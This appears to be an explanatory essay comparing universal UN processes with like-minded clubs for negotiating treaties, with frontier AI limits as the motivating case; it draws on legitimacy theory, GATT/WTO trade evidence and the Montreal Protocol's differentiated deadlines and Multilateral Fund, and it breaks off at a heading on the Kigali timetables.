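# Universal and Like-Minded Treaty Forums: Legitimacy, Effectiveness and Limits on Frontier AI

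## Why states accept a treaty: taking part in it, or seeing it work

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. Governments that want a treaty on a problem that crosses many borders must choose where to negotiate it. One option is a forum open to every country, usually under the United Nations (UN), which has 193 member states. The other is a small group of governments that already agree on the aim and can settle a text faster. States have faced this choice in trade, environmental protection, tax and crime, and now face it for artificial intelligence (AI).

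Suppose some governments want a binding limit on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Twenty willing states could draft it in a year. That number is realistic, since leaders from 20 countries had joined a Finnish-Norwegian call for control of such models at its launch in September (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). Their text could be strict because they would all support its aim. But more than 170 other governments would first see it when it was finished, and some of them might host the developers or data centres that the limit has to cover. Alternatively, all 193 states could negotiate for several years. Each could then object and propose amendments, and would find it harder afterwards to dismiss the result as somebody else's rule. However, the text would probably be weaker, and the models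 would have advanced in the meantime.

The UN version is a universal process, meaning that every UN member state may take part in the negotiation on equal formal terms. The twenty states form a club, a group that makes rules among its members and chooses who may join. They are also a like-minded coalition because they share an aim from the start. The resulting agreements differ in breadth (how many states or how much of the relevant activity they cover) and depth (how much they change what states would otherwise have done). For example, a treaty has great breadth but no depth if every country joins because it requires nothing new.

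Negotiators commonly use two devices to get some of both. Differentiated obligations are duties that vary between groups of countries in level, timing or support, so a poorer state might get a later deadline or money to help it comply. A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims and institutions and leaves the detailed duties to later agreements, called protocols.

### Two grounds for accepting a rule

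The usual vocabulary for this choice comes from Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist who studied the European Union (EU). *Governing in Europe* (Scharpf, 1999) argued that economic integration was weakening national governments' capacity to solve problems, and with it their democratic legitimacy, while European institutions only partly made up for the loss. *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (Scharpf, 2003) describes legitimacy as resting on shared beliefs that oblige people to comply with a rule even when it goes against their interests and they could break it with little harm to themselves. In modern democracies, it argues, those beliefs come from trust that decisions respond to what the governed want ("government by the people") and trust that policies solve their common problems ("government for the people").

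When applied to treaties, input legitimacy means that the states bound by a rule accept it because they had a fair part in making it. Output legitimacy means that they accept it because it solves the problem it was made to solve.

Scharpf argues that the legitimacy a rule needs depends on how much it burdens the people under it. A policy that leaves everyone better off needs little justification, while one that infringes on life, liberty, property or deeply held values needs a strong one. On his account, few Europeans questioned the EU's legitimacy for decades because most of what it did had broad support among governments and affected few sensitive interests. A limit on frontier AI would need strong justification, because it would stop firms, and perhaps whole countries, from doing something they value highly.

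For Scharpf, the output side of legitimacy includes getting things done, but also courts, bills of rights and veto positions that protect the common interest against majorities and self-interested rulers. Capacity to act falls as more actors hold a veto. To overcome deadlock in the EU, Scharpf proposed letting groups of member states agree on solutions that apply only to the group, a modest form of the club option. However, he held that in national democracies, good performance in one dimension of legitimacy cannot fully make up for a deficit in another.

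Keohane (2006), in *The Contingent Legitimacy of Multilateralism*, applied both terms to organisations of states and drew the stronger conclusion that, for bodies such as the UN, output legitimacy depends on input legitimacy. These bodies are not notably efficient. They have to ask states for money when a crisis comes, and they have relied on others for demanding operations, such as NATO in Bosnia and Australia in East Timor. They can therefore be effective only if governments comply willingly, which requires governments to accept how the decision was made. The case for including everyone is that it brings more objections into the open, improves the discussion and leads more governments to accept the result.

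Keohane also gives reasons to doubt this picture. A weak state with an equal vote participates only nominally if it lacks the staff to analyse a complicated text or does not dare to defy a powerful neighbour, creditor or trading partner. And several of the best-known successes of multilateral cooperation began with a powerful state acting first. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), for instance, grew out of the Marshall Plan, an American initiative. That record is hard to reconcile with the view that a good international rule has to start with every state taking part.

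### Legitimate by what standard, and for whom

An institution is legitimate in the normative, or moral, sense when its practices meet standards that someone has stated and defended, as Keohane puts it. It is legitimate in the sociological sense when the relevant audiences in fact accept it as appropriate and worth obeying. The two senses coincide when the audience believes the theory behind the standard. In Keohane's example, nearly all Americans accept that the Supreme Court may strike down laws, so the practice is legitimate in both senses.

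The standard for treaties is less settled. One theory holds that it is enough for states to agree under established rules. Bodansky (1999), in *The Legitimacy of International Governance*, cites critics who object that "one state, one vote" lets undemocratic governments that represent a small fraction of the world's people carry a decision. A treaty also has several audiences. Governments decide whether to join, officials carry the treaty out, and citizens can punish a government for either. A diplomat may care mostly about who drafted the text and a voter about whether it works, so researchers study the question with survey experiments instead of trying to settle it by argument.

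Bodansky also warns against circular reasoning. If legitimacy means whatever makes states comply without coercion, then every treaty that states follow willingly is legitimate by definition, and nobody can ask whether legitimacy led them to comply. Compliance is also poor evidence of acceptance, because states sometimes obey out of fear or calculation. This is important for clubs, because outsiders sometimes follow their rules without having approved of them.

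Jens Steffek, a political scientist at the Technical University of Darmstadt, argues that an international organisation's output legitimacy depends on whether its results serve the global public interest. In *The output legitimacy of international organizations and the global public interest*, Steffek (2015) rejects the widespread view that output legitimacy is another word for effectiveness or efficiency. The organisation also has to keep powerful factions in check, protect human rights and base its decisions on good knowledge. If a club treaty reduced the number of dangerous AI models but also locked in the market position of its members' own companies, it would be effective, but its output legitimacy would still be in doubt by Steffek's test.

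More participation may not always help. Steffek (2014) warned in *The democratic output legitimacy of international organizations* that some ways of opening up an organisation may strengthen powerful nations relative to weaker ones, and well-organised industry lobbies relative to everyone else. Some insulation from political pressure may therefore serve the public better. But it risks paternalism, where experts act on the interests they assume citizens have without hearing the ones citizens express.

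### Consent, ratification and states that stay out

A treaty legally binds a state only if that state consents, under rules set out in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Negotiators first adopt a text, which settles the wording but does not yet commit any state to carry it out. States then sign. Signature can itself express consent to be bound, but in modern practice states often give that consent later, in a separate act of ratification (Bradley, *Treaty Signature*, 2011). For a treaty with many parties, ratification usually means depositing a formal document with a body such as the UN. The interval gives governments time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. Until a signatory ratifies or makes clear that it will not, it must refrain from acts that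 would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

A state that did not sign a treaty can often join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. The treaty normally specifies when it enters into force. If it doesn't, and the negotiating states have not agreed on this separately, it enters into force only once all of them have consented.

A state that has not consented to a treaty is a non-party. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no rights or obligations for a non-party unless it consents, and it must accept any obligation expressly in writing. A treaty rule may also bind non-parties if it becomes customary international law, meaning a general practice that states accept as law, but a new limit on a new technology is unlikely to be able to rely on this. Non-parties do the most damage in a weakest-link problem, where the least restrained actor sets the level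 of safety for everyone. If one country outside an AI treaty can release a model that endangers the rest, the parties' own compliance protects them very little.

Therefore, neither twenty states nor a majority in the UN General Assembly can legislate for other states. A state can, however, consent in advance to a procedure for making rules. Bodansky separates specific consent to a particular rule from general consent to a way of making rules, as when UN members agree in the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions. General consent makes later rules quicker to adopt, but those rules can also differ more from what a government knowingly accepted. States have seldom agreed to lawmaking by majority.

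### Consensus and voting

Majorities matter earlier, when negotiators adopt the text. Under the Vienna Convention, an international conference adopts a treaty text by a two-thirds vote of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Outside a conference, every state that took part in the drafting must agree. In the General Assembly, Article 18 of the United Nations Charter gives each member one vote and requires a two-thirds majority for important questions.

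In practice, delegates avoid voting. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* reports that roughly 80% of General Assembly resolutions pass by consensus, meaning without a vote. Consensus is weaker than unanimity because a government can dislike several paragraphs, record its reservations and still let the text through. Any member can end it by asking for a vote. The UN explains that it seeks consensus because Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, and governments that lose a vote are less likely to act on them.

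The Arms Trade Treaty was adopted in 2013 by a vote, after an attempt at consensus failed. *What is the Meaning of "Consensus" in International Decision Making?* recounts that the negotiating conference's rules required consensus, and that Syria, Iran and North Korea objected to the text. The conference therefore failed to adopt it. A few days later, supporters took the treaty to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The three objectors could no longer block the text, but the vote did not make them parties to the treaty. Consensus gives reluctant governments more leverage over a treaty's content, which is likely to weaken its commitments, while voting removes that leverage but may leave those governments outside the treaty.

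### Four complaints about rules made in clubs

A club treaty places no legal obligations on states that have not consented to it, but many developing countries complain that it affects them in practice. Roberto Bissio of Social Watch, a civil-society network, makes this complaint too, quoting in *Club governance* a definition on which such groups govern "beyond the immediate circle of actual club members". A bank or an exporter in a country outside the club may have to follow its standards to keep access to loans, customers or technology. Developing countries do not all agree on this, and some belong to both kinds of group. Chile, for example, joined the OECD in 2010 and stayed in the G77, the developing countries' group at the UN.

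The most basic grievance is having no seat at the drafting. Bissio describes the OECD as setting standards that it wants to become universal, which non-members can only accept or reject. Membership can also look arbitrary. When finance ministers formed the G20, a forum of large economies, they included South Africa but not Nigeria or Egypt. Clubs reply that 193 governments are too many to work efficiently, an argument also made for small-group climate talks, and that giving Iceland the same vote as India is hardly democratic. Bissio answers that world football manages well enough with 211 member associations and equal votes. The comparison is weak, because a football association gains matches by joining, whereas a country can gain by staying out of a treaty that restrains its industry. The clubs are probably right that smaller groups work faster, but that does not explain why they chose these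 members or why they could not consult the states their rules would affect.

Standards also tend to fit the administrations of the states that write them. A rule that requires specialised inspectors and testing laboratories may be a modest expense for a rich ministry but out of reach for a poor one, whose lack of means can then look like unwillingness. Club members can reply that the problem determines how strict the standard must be, and that they can offer training, money or later deadlines to those who need them. That is a serious argument in a weakest-link problem. Still, drafters have to find out what other governments cannot do, and the people who know are mostly not involved in the drafting. A universal process only partly solves this, for the reason Keohane gave about nominal participation. Bissio reports that the United States sends 30 officials to the International Monetary Fund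 to support its representative there, a number few poor countries could match.

Outsiders also object that they pay to adapt while members' firms and treasuries gain. Promises of compensation may not help much. In Bissio's account, developing countries in the G20 went along with the rich countries' bank rescues after 2008 in exchange for progress in the Doha Round of trade talks, but that progress never came. Clubs answer that financial stability or safer technology benefits everyone, including those who contributed nothing. Scharpf reasonably suggests that voters should expect an international bargain to leave them better off than no agreement would, but not to give them the outcome they would have liked best. Members presumably expect a club treaty to pass that test, since they chose to join. Outsiders may not end up better off, because nobody had to obtain their agreement and their share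 of a common benefit may be smaller than the cost of adapting.

The complaint most directly relevant to technology is that countries that already have a capability decide who else may acquire it and on what terms. Entry to a club can work in a similar way. Bissio notes that some observers see accession to the OECD as graduation from developing-country status. With frontier AI, the worry is that a cap at the present level would keep today's leaders in place and stop everyone behind them. Clubs reply that restrictions are based on risk rather than rank, that the same cap binds their own members, and that any state meeting the conditions may join.

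Outsiders can check that reply. Keohane describes truly multilateral organisations as open to all states that meet specified criteria. If the club publishes conditions that a newcomer can realistically meet, and members apply them to their own developers, the reply is fairly convincing. If members judge applicants case by case or exempt their own companies, outsiders have good reason to think that the limit protects the members' lead.

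## World trade rules: does adding members make an agreement weaker?

The founders of a club that admits every state meeting its conditions may worry that each new member will weaken the rules. If they are right, governments face a trade-off between breadth and depth. Bringing more states into the rule-making would increase input legitimacy but reduce output legitimacy, because the rules would be less effective.

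Trade is a good field for testing whether adding members weakens an agreement, because one agreement grew from a handful of members to most of the world and economists can estimate its effect on trade. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) limited tariffs, or taxes on imports. Twenty-three countries negotiated it in 1947, and ten of them were members by mid-1948. It had 88 members by the early 1980s. In 1995 the World Trade Organization (WTO) succeeded it, adding rules on services and intellectual property. The WTO now has more than 160 members.

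Gilligan, in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), points out that the GATT's founders turned no country away for being too protectionist, and that India, then one of the most protectionist states in the world, was an early member. The original group made up about 60% of the world's market economies. Even so, most observers regard the early GATT as a serious agreement that cut high post-war tariffs.

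### How consensus limits a growing organisation

The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) allowed majority votes, but members soon began deciding by consensus, and the WTO's founding agreement made that practice official. Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021) argue in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* that consensus gave every member an effective veto both when members negotiated new rules and when they enforced old ones.

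Each new member of a trade agreement is one more government that might reject a proposed rule. This slows the adoption of new rules and can also weaken existing ones. The GATT mainly restricted tariffs on manufactured goods. A government that could no longer raise those tariffs could still protect its industries in other ways, such as through technical regulations or an undervalued currency, and the members could not agree to prohibit these substitutes. The tariff rules therefore achieved less over time, although they remained in force.

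Enforcement had a similar weakness. A member that suspected a violation could ask for a panel to investigate, but the panel's report took effect only by consensus, so the losing country could block it. Panels responded by writing cautious reports. According to figures that Bearce and colleagues take from earlier research, losing defendants complied fully in only two-fifths of cases and not at all in nearly a third.

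The negotiations also became longer. The Tokyo Round took six years and two months, ending in 1979. The Uruguay Round, which created the WTO, took more than eight years. It ended in agreement largely because the United States and the European Community used their economic power to close it. Members then reversed the rule on dispute panels, so that it now takes a consensus to reject a report. But they kept consensus for new rules, and the Doha Round, which began in 2001, effectively ended in 2015 without a deal. That round was a "single undertaking", in which nothing was agreed until everything was agreed, so a government that disliked one chapter could hold up all the others.

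However, an agreement's procedures matter as well as its number of members. The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals against panel reports, has seven seats and needs three judges for a case. Any member can block an appointment. The United States, a founding member, did so repeatedly, and by December 2019 only one judge was left. An agreement with ten members and the same rule would have been just as vulnerable. Goldstein and Sykes, of Stanford University, describe an "informal exit" of the United States from the WTO under President Trump. They trace it to two decades of American frustration with consensus, the single undertaking and an Appellate Body that treated its own past decisions as binding. They describe the original GATT as more flexible, which suggests that rigid procedures caused some of the damage that people attribute to size.

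### Starting small and admitting others later

The best-known argument for starting with few members comes from the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). Gilligan explains it with eleven states that pollute the same body of water, numbered from state 1, which wants a treaty to allow the least pollution, to state 11, which wants it to allow the most. The treaty's members choose a single limit for all of them by majority vote. The middle member's preferred limit wins, because a majority would vote down anything stricter or looser.

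If all eleven states join, the middle one is state 6. If only states 1 to 5 make a treaty, the middle one is state 3, and the limit is much stricter. The resulting advice is to start with the committed states and admit others one at a time, as each becomes willing to accept something close to the existing limit. (The original model requires a two-thirds majority, which does not change the logic.) European integration seems to fit this pattern. Six states founded the European Community, and other Western European governments would probably not have signed a treaty that went as far as theirs.

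The drawback of waiting is that the treaty does nothing in the meantime about pollution from the six states outside it. States 1 and 2 also wanted less pollution than the treaty's single limit allows, so they could pollute more than before and still comply.

The trade-off can arise even without voting. Gilligan describes another model, by Tamar London, Branislav Slantchev and Randall Stone, in which a dominant power asks every member to contribute the same percentage of its national income to a common purpose. Small states are unwilling to pay as large a percentage as big ones, so the dominant power may leave some of them out to keep the percentage high. The two models have little in common except that every member has the same duty.

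### Letting states have different limits

Gilligan therefore built a model without the identical duty. Each state chooses how much to pollute. It has a preferred amount for itself and would like everyone else to pollute nothing. Its welfare is

U_i = −(x_i − z_i)² − Σ_{j≠i} x_j²

where x_i is the amount state i emits, z_i is the amount it would emit without a treaty, and the sum runs over all the other states. A state loses when it has to move away from its own preferred amount, and it loses when others pollute. Members cannot keep the benefits of cleaner water from non-members, which Gilligan considers the harder case for cooperation.

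In the model, a randomly chosen state proposes a treaty that lists the members and sets a separate pollution limit for each. If any invited state refuses, there is no treaty in that round, and a proposer is again chosen at random. Once a treaty is in force, members punish a state that cheats by returning to their old pollution levels for a set period. The model assumes that states know one another's preferences and care enough about the future for this threat to deter them.

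Under these assumptions, the proposer invites every state that matters to the problem, and adding a state never loosens the limits on the other invited states. This is because even a small cut by a newcomer makes existing members better off. Before the newcomer joined, they were getting just enough from the treaty to accept it and comply, so the proposer can now ask for deeper cuts without losing them. The proposer may keep some of the gain by cutting less itself.

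In one of Gilligan's numerical examples, four states would each emit 1 unit without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among all five reduces the total to 2.18. If the four exclude the fifth, the total is 3.47. Part of the difference comes from the fifth state's own emissions, but the four also cut less, emitting 1.47 units together instead of 0.84.

The model's weak point is its requirement that every state accept the treaty. In this example, the fifth state would be better off outside, where it could keep emitting 2 units while the others cut their emissions. It joins only because its refusal would delay the treaty for everyone. Real treaties usually enter into force without some of the relevant states, and a government that knows this has good reason to stay out. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation. So the model explains convincingly why a reluctant member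 need not weaken a treaty, but much less convincingly why a reluctant state would join.

The case for starting small still holds for policies that cannot vary between members. A currency union has one money supply, and before European monetary union governments argued about whether a "hard core" should go first. When the European Community adopted a common external tariff, some members had to raise their tariffs on frozen chicken, and the United States retaliated.

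### Five states, three treaties

To illustrate the disagreement, suppose five states would accept pollution cuts of at most 50, 40, 30, 10 and 5 units.

| Treaty | Cut by each state | Total cut | Lowest cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level for all five | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Club of three at one level | 30, 30, 30, 0, 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Separate levels for all five | 50, 40, 30, 10, 5 | 135 | 5 |

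If every state must make the same cut, a treaty with all five states can require only 5 units each. The three most willing states can agree on 30 each, and their total of 90 is the highest that any common level can produce, so Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's advice is sound in this case. If each state can have its own level, the three would cut a total of 120, and the other two would add 15 without anyone having to cut less.

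The most a state will accept can depend on what other states do, though the example treats it as fixed. A government willing to cut 50 might refuse if a competitor next door had to cut only 5. It might also agree to more than 50 if enough others joined, as in Gilligan's model. Separate levels therefore work only if the states with heavier duties accept the reason for the difference. The best-known attempt to provide such a reason is the ozone treaty, which gave developing countries later deadlines and paid some of their costs.

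### When only the lowest cut counts

Adding up the cuts makes sense if each unit cut is worth about the same wherever it comes from, as with greenhouse gases. Gilligan's formula also adds up the harm from each state. But totals are misleading in a weakest-link problem. The textbook example is a low-lying island where each landowner builds the sea wall along their own stretch of coast. The water comes in at the lowest point, so the wall's height elsewhere makes no difference.

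Suppose the figures in the table are wall heights instead of cuts in pollution. The treaty with separate levels has a total of 135 but protects the island only up to 5, the same as the uniform treaty with a total of 25. The club of three has a total of 90 but leaves two gaps, so it protects nobody. Raising the fifth state's wall from 5 to 10 would double everyone's protection, while raising the first state's from 50 to 100 would add no protection.

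This changes the choice between a club and a universal process, because a club cannot make up for missing states by being stricter with its own members. It would do better to spend its money on the state that is furthest behind. Separate levels of obligation also lose most of their appeal, since a permanently lower standard for a poorer state in effect lowers the standard for everyone. That state can still have more time or financial help, though everyone remains exposed until it catches up.

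However, a weakest-link problem does not always need 193 parties, since a landlocked state, for example, has no sea wall to build. Gilligan likewise counts only the states relevant to the issue, such as the Black Sea's coastal states for a treaty to clean up that sea. A small club can be enough if it includes every state that could cause the harm. If one is missing, the agreement fails even with 190 parties. For frontier AI, the membership needed depends largely on how many countries could host a dangerous model, and that number may grow.

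### What happened to trade as membership grew

Bearce and colleagues tested the trade-off with a gravity model, the standard statistical tool for explaining trade between pairs of countries. It starts from the observation that countries trade more if their economies are large and close together. They used it to estimate how much more one country imports from another when both belong to the GATT or the WTO, and whether that effect changes with the number of members. They treated this effect on trade as the organisation's actual depth.

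Their main dataset has 681,086 observations from 1948 to 2012, each recording one country's imports from another in one year. The model controls for anything permanent about a pair of countries, such as distance or a shared language, and for anything that affects all of a country's imports or exports in a given year, such as a recession.

When the GATT had only ten members, it raised imports between them by about 20%. The effect shrank as countries joined, and by about 1964, when there were around 60 members, it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The WTO began with a much larger effect, nearly 50% in 1995, when it had 98 members by the study's count. By 2005, when it had about 148, its effect was also statistically indistinguishable from zero. Smaller regional and bilateral trade agreements raised imports by about half on average over the whole period.

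The evidence for a decline is stronger for the WTO than for the GATT. In the main model, the estimated fall in the GATT's effect is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it could be chance. Under a stricter method that includes pairs of countries with no trade, the GATT had no detectable effect at any membership size, and the WTO had one only below about 125 members. With an older dataset and fewer controls, the GATT's effect declined as membership grew but never disappeared. The size of the effect depends heavily on the method, but none of the three approaches suggests that either organisation became more effective as it grew.

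The decline may have other explanations. Each institution gained members as it aged, and members probably made the easiest tariff cuts first. A later version of the study controls for each institution's age. The estimated decline remains with this control, but it is steeper for the GATT and shallower for the WTO than without it.

A more serious difficulty is that the estimate is an average over all pairs of members. It could fall because the founders began to cooperate less with one another, as the theory predicts, or because newcomers gained little while the founders cooperated as much as before. Gowa and Kim (2005), in *An Exclusive Country Club*, found that the GATT's benefits were much more unevenly spread than people had assumed, which makes the second explanation plausible. If it is right, adding members did not weaken the agreement for those already in it. The total can also rise while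 the average falls, because ten members form 45 pairs and 60 members form 1,770.

### What attracts states to demanding treaties

If depth drives states away, demanding treaties should have fewer parties. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested this on 211 environmental treaties and protocols. They recorded whether each text contained features such as numerical targets or an enforcement mechanism. They compared how many states had ratified each one by 2006, allowing for how long it had been open. Depth here means what the text demands and how it backs up those demands, regardless of what states later did.

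Treaties with specific numerical targets had 30% fewer ratifications than otherwise similar treaties without them, as the trade-off predicts. The researchers expected monitoring and enforcement to deter states as well, but neither made a statistically significant difference. Treaties with procedures for settling disputes had 29% more ratifications. Those that offered financial or technical help to all members had 79% more, and those that reserved help for developing countries had 648% more, or about seven and a half times as many.

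That last number probably overstates the effect of the assistance itself. As the researchers recognise, negotiators are more likely to offer assistance when they need developing countries to join and expect them to. The sample also appears to include some treaties that few developing countries would have joined with or without aid, such as a European convention on the transport of animals. Still, the effect was larger among the poorest countries, as we would expect if the money matters.

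The finding on enforcement also calls for caution, because Bernauer and colleagues recorded only whether a mechanism existed. They concede that most of those in environmental treaties may have little force, in which case states would have no reason to fear them. In *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles on environmental treaty ratification*, Spilker and Koubi followed individual countries' decisions over time. They found that strong obligations, monitoring, enforcement and dispute settlement all made ratification less likely, while assistance made it more likely. The two studies therefore differ on dispute settlement and enforcement, but both found that precise obligations deter states from joining and that assistance encourages them to join.

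Neither study covers treaties that governments failed to conclude. If negotiators had already removed everything a large group would reject, the finished texts would look easy to ratify. Bernauer and colleagues accept that the trade-off may occur during negotiation, and that their figures probably understate how much specific targets deter states. This matters for any treaty that would impose hard limits, because agreeing on a text may be the difficult part.

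### First agreements and later ones

Chacha and Nussipov (2021), in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, come closer to that stage by looking at the depth of the deals that governments reached. They examined 234 trade agreements and found a trade-off between breadth and depth in first agreements among several states, where larger groups tend to want more different things. They did not find it in follow-up agreements, and their explanation is that governments learn from the first deal how to cooperate more deeply. They also did not find it in agreements between a regional bloc and an outside country, probably because the bloc settles its internal differences first, so the negotiation resembles one between two parties.

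This can be reconciled with the WTO's record, even though the GATT's members had decades in which to learn, because the studies measure different things. Chacha and Nussipov look at the agreements themselves, while Bearce and colleagues look at the trade that followed. Successive GATT rounds added rules on paper even while the estimated effect on trade declined. Deeper texts do not always produce more trade. *In Too Deep?* (Herman 2024), a working paper from the US International Trade Commission, found that each additional provision in a trade agreement brings a smaller gain, and that beyond some point further provisions reduce trade. The environmental studies measure whether states join a text once it exists. A large group could well struggle over its first text, poorer states could still ratify it because it comes with money, and its effect could fade later as governments find ways around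 it.

A fairly shallow agreement can also be a deliberate choice. The GATT limited tariffs but left governments mostly free to set their own domestic standards. *Geopolitics and Shallow Integration* (Mattoo, Ruta and Staiger, 2026) shows in a formal model that this approach can still support efficient trade cooperation when great powers are rivals. It works for trade because two countries can gain from lower tariffs while keeping different rules at home. In a weakest-link problem, however, the domestic rule a government most wants to keep may be the one that endangers everyone else.

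## The Montreal Protocol: later deadlines and paid costs for developing countries

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. It first covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams, and halons, used to put out fires. It is a protocol to a framework convention, the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. Twenty-four states and the European Economic Community signed it the day it was adopted. It now has 198 parties, including every UN member, and they have to do far more than the first signatories agreed to. The GATT and the WTO, by contrast, seem to have had less effect on trade as they grew.

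Governments negotiated the Protocol under the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), any state could join, and eight of the 24 original signatories were developing countries, so it did not start as a club in the strict sense. But it could take effect with only eleven ratifications, provided that those parties accounted for two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals in 1986. Developed countries accounted for about 88%, so a small group was enough if it included the biggest users. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would have started with the most willing states instead.

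The protocol's first requirements were moderate. Developed countries had to freeze their CFC use at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from mid-1993 and to 50% from mid-1998.

### A ten-year delay for low users

Article 5 gave developing countries more time to cut their use of the controlled chemicals. Under the 1987 rule, as described in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a developing country qualified if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person per year. It could then delay each cut by ten years, as long as it stayed within that limit. When its cuts began, it would measure them from its average use in 1995 to 1997 or from 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower.

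"Use" here means production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by how much ozone it destroys. A tonne of CFC-11 counts as one tonne, a tonne of CFC-113 as 0.8 and a tonne of halon-1301 as ten.

India had about 850 million people in 1990, so its ceiling of 0.3 kg per person came to 255,000 tonnes a year. All developing countries together had used about 141,000 tonnes in 1986, before weighting. Even if India had used all of that, its consumption would have been only 0.17 kg per person, so it easily qualified. China, with 1.13 billion people, had a ceiling of about 340,000 tonnes.

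Ceilings this high could have defeated the treaty's purpose. Halving CFC use in developed countries would save about 515,000 tonnes a year. If use in India and China had grown to their ceilings, it would have added roughly 450,000 tonnes, cancelling most of that saving. The delay let developing countries join at little cost, but it gave them no reason to avoid building new CFC factories in the meantime.

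### Restrictions on trade with outsiders

The treaty also made staying out costly by restricting trade with non-parties. Under the 1987 rules in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, each party had to ban imports of the chemicals from non-parties by January 1990, within a year of the treaty's entry into force. Parties also had to list products that contained the chemicals and stop importing those from non-parties, unless they objected to the list. They agreed to study a further ban on goods made with the chemicals, even if none remained in the product. The amended version in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* also bans every party from exporting the chemicals to non-parties, starting in January 1993.

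An outsider would therefore lose most of its foreign suppliers of CFCs and some of its customers for refrigerators. This puts pressure on states that have not consented to the treaty, and many developing countries object to such pressure when it comes from clubs. Under the Protocol, however, any state can end the pressure by joining. Parties may also trade with a non-party if they find that it complies fully with the controls and it has supplied the data to show this.

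Under the amended article, a state that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical also counts as a non-party for that chemical. So a government that ratified the 1987 treaty but none of the later amendments would face new trade bans as the list of controlled chemicals grew.

### Why India and China waited

Neither India nor China signed the protocol in 1987, although together they had more than a third of the world's people. Their governments argued that rich countries had caused nearly all the damage. A few Western and Japanese companies held the patents on the likely substitutes, so Indian and Chinese households might have to pay more for refrigerators just when many of them could begin to afford one. The 1987 text committed parties only to "facilitate" aid and access to technology, without naming a sum or creating a fund.

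Parties addressed these objections in London in June 1990. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, they tightened the existing limits, added ten more CFCs and two other chemicals, and set up the Multilateral Fund. Developed countries had to stop using CFCs by 2000, and developing countries ten years later. The Fund started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, and parties agreed that this could rise by $80 million if more countries joined, which in practice meant China and India.

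Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10*, the Fund pays developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", which are the extra expenses of complying, such as converting a refrigerator factory to a different coolant. Developed countries pay into the Fund in proportion to their UN dues, on top of their other aid.

The London amendments gave developing countries some leverage if the money did not come. Under the amended *Article 5*, their ability to meet the controls "will depend upon" financial help and technology transfer. A developing country that has taken all practicable steps but still cannot comply because this help was inadequate can notify the Ozone Secretariat. The other parties must then consider the case at their next meeting, and until they do, nobody may start non-compliance proceedings against that country.

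Developing countries also gained more control over decisions. An Executive Committee with balanced membership runs the Fund. In 2025 it had seven members from developing countries, including China, Lesotho and Togo, and seven from other countries, including the United States and Japan, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025). If the parties cannot reach consensus on the Fund, a decision needs two-thirds of all votes, including majorities of both developing countries and the rest, so neither group can outvote the other.

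China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. Each accepted the Protocol and the London Amendment on the same day, so neither ever belonged to the treaty on its 1987 terms.

### How the limits became stricter

The parties can make an "adjustment" to tighten limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers, and it binds every party without a new ratification. This is an example of what Bodansky calls general consent. In 1987, an adjustment without consensus needed two-thirds of the votes, from parties that accounted for at least half of the parties' total use of the chemicals, which favoured the big users. The London meeting replaced the use requirement with separate majorities of developing countries and other countries. Adding a new chemical still takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

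Governments that wanted to go further worked as a coalition inside the treaty, where they could press the others to follow. In London, a group including West Germany, Sweden and New Zealand declared that they would phase out CFCs by 1997. A year later, seven European governments called for stricter controls on all parties. At their 1992 meeting in Copenhagen, the parties brought the developed countries' deadline for CFCs forward to 1996 and added controls on three more groups of chemicals.

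### What the Fund paid for

From 1991 to 2025, governments pledged $5.14 billion to the Multilateral Fund, which approved $4.49 billion in spending and disbursed $3.90 billion, according to the Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. It has supported projects in 144 developing countries, which have ended the production and use of 510,094 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by the damage they do to the ozone layer. That total can count the same chemical twice, once when a factory stops making it and again when a customer stops using it.

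UNEP's 2025 report gives separate, slightly earlier figures for production and use. Projects had ended 205,377 weighted tonnes of production, about 90% of it in Asia and the Pacific, and 293,228 tonnes of use. Both totals exceeded the projects' plans. Some of this reduction would probably have happened without the Fund, since manufacturers in developing countries also had to adapt as their suppliers and export markets changed.

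Producers worldwide made at least 1.15 million tonnes of CFCs and halons in 1986. The Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026 that the parties had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Most of what remains is hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage and served as temporary substitutes for CFCs.

All parties eventually had to stop making and using CFCs and halons, apart from a few exempted uses. Developing countries got later deadlines and funding, but no permanent right to use more than other parties. They must also phase out HCFCs by 2030, with a small allowance until 2040, mainly for servicing existing equipment. The reporting duties and the ban on trade with countries outside the treaty apply to all parties.

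### Four timetables in Kigali

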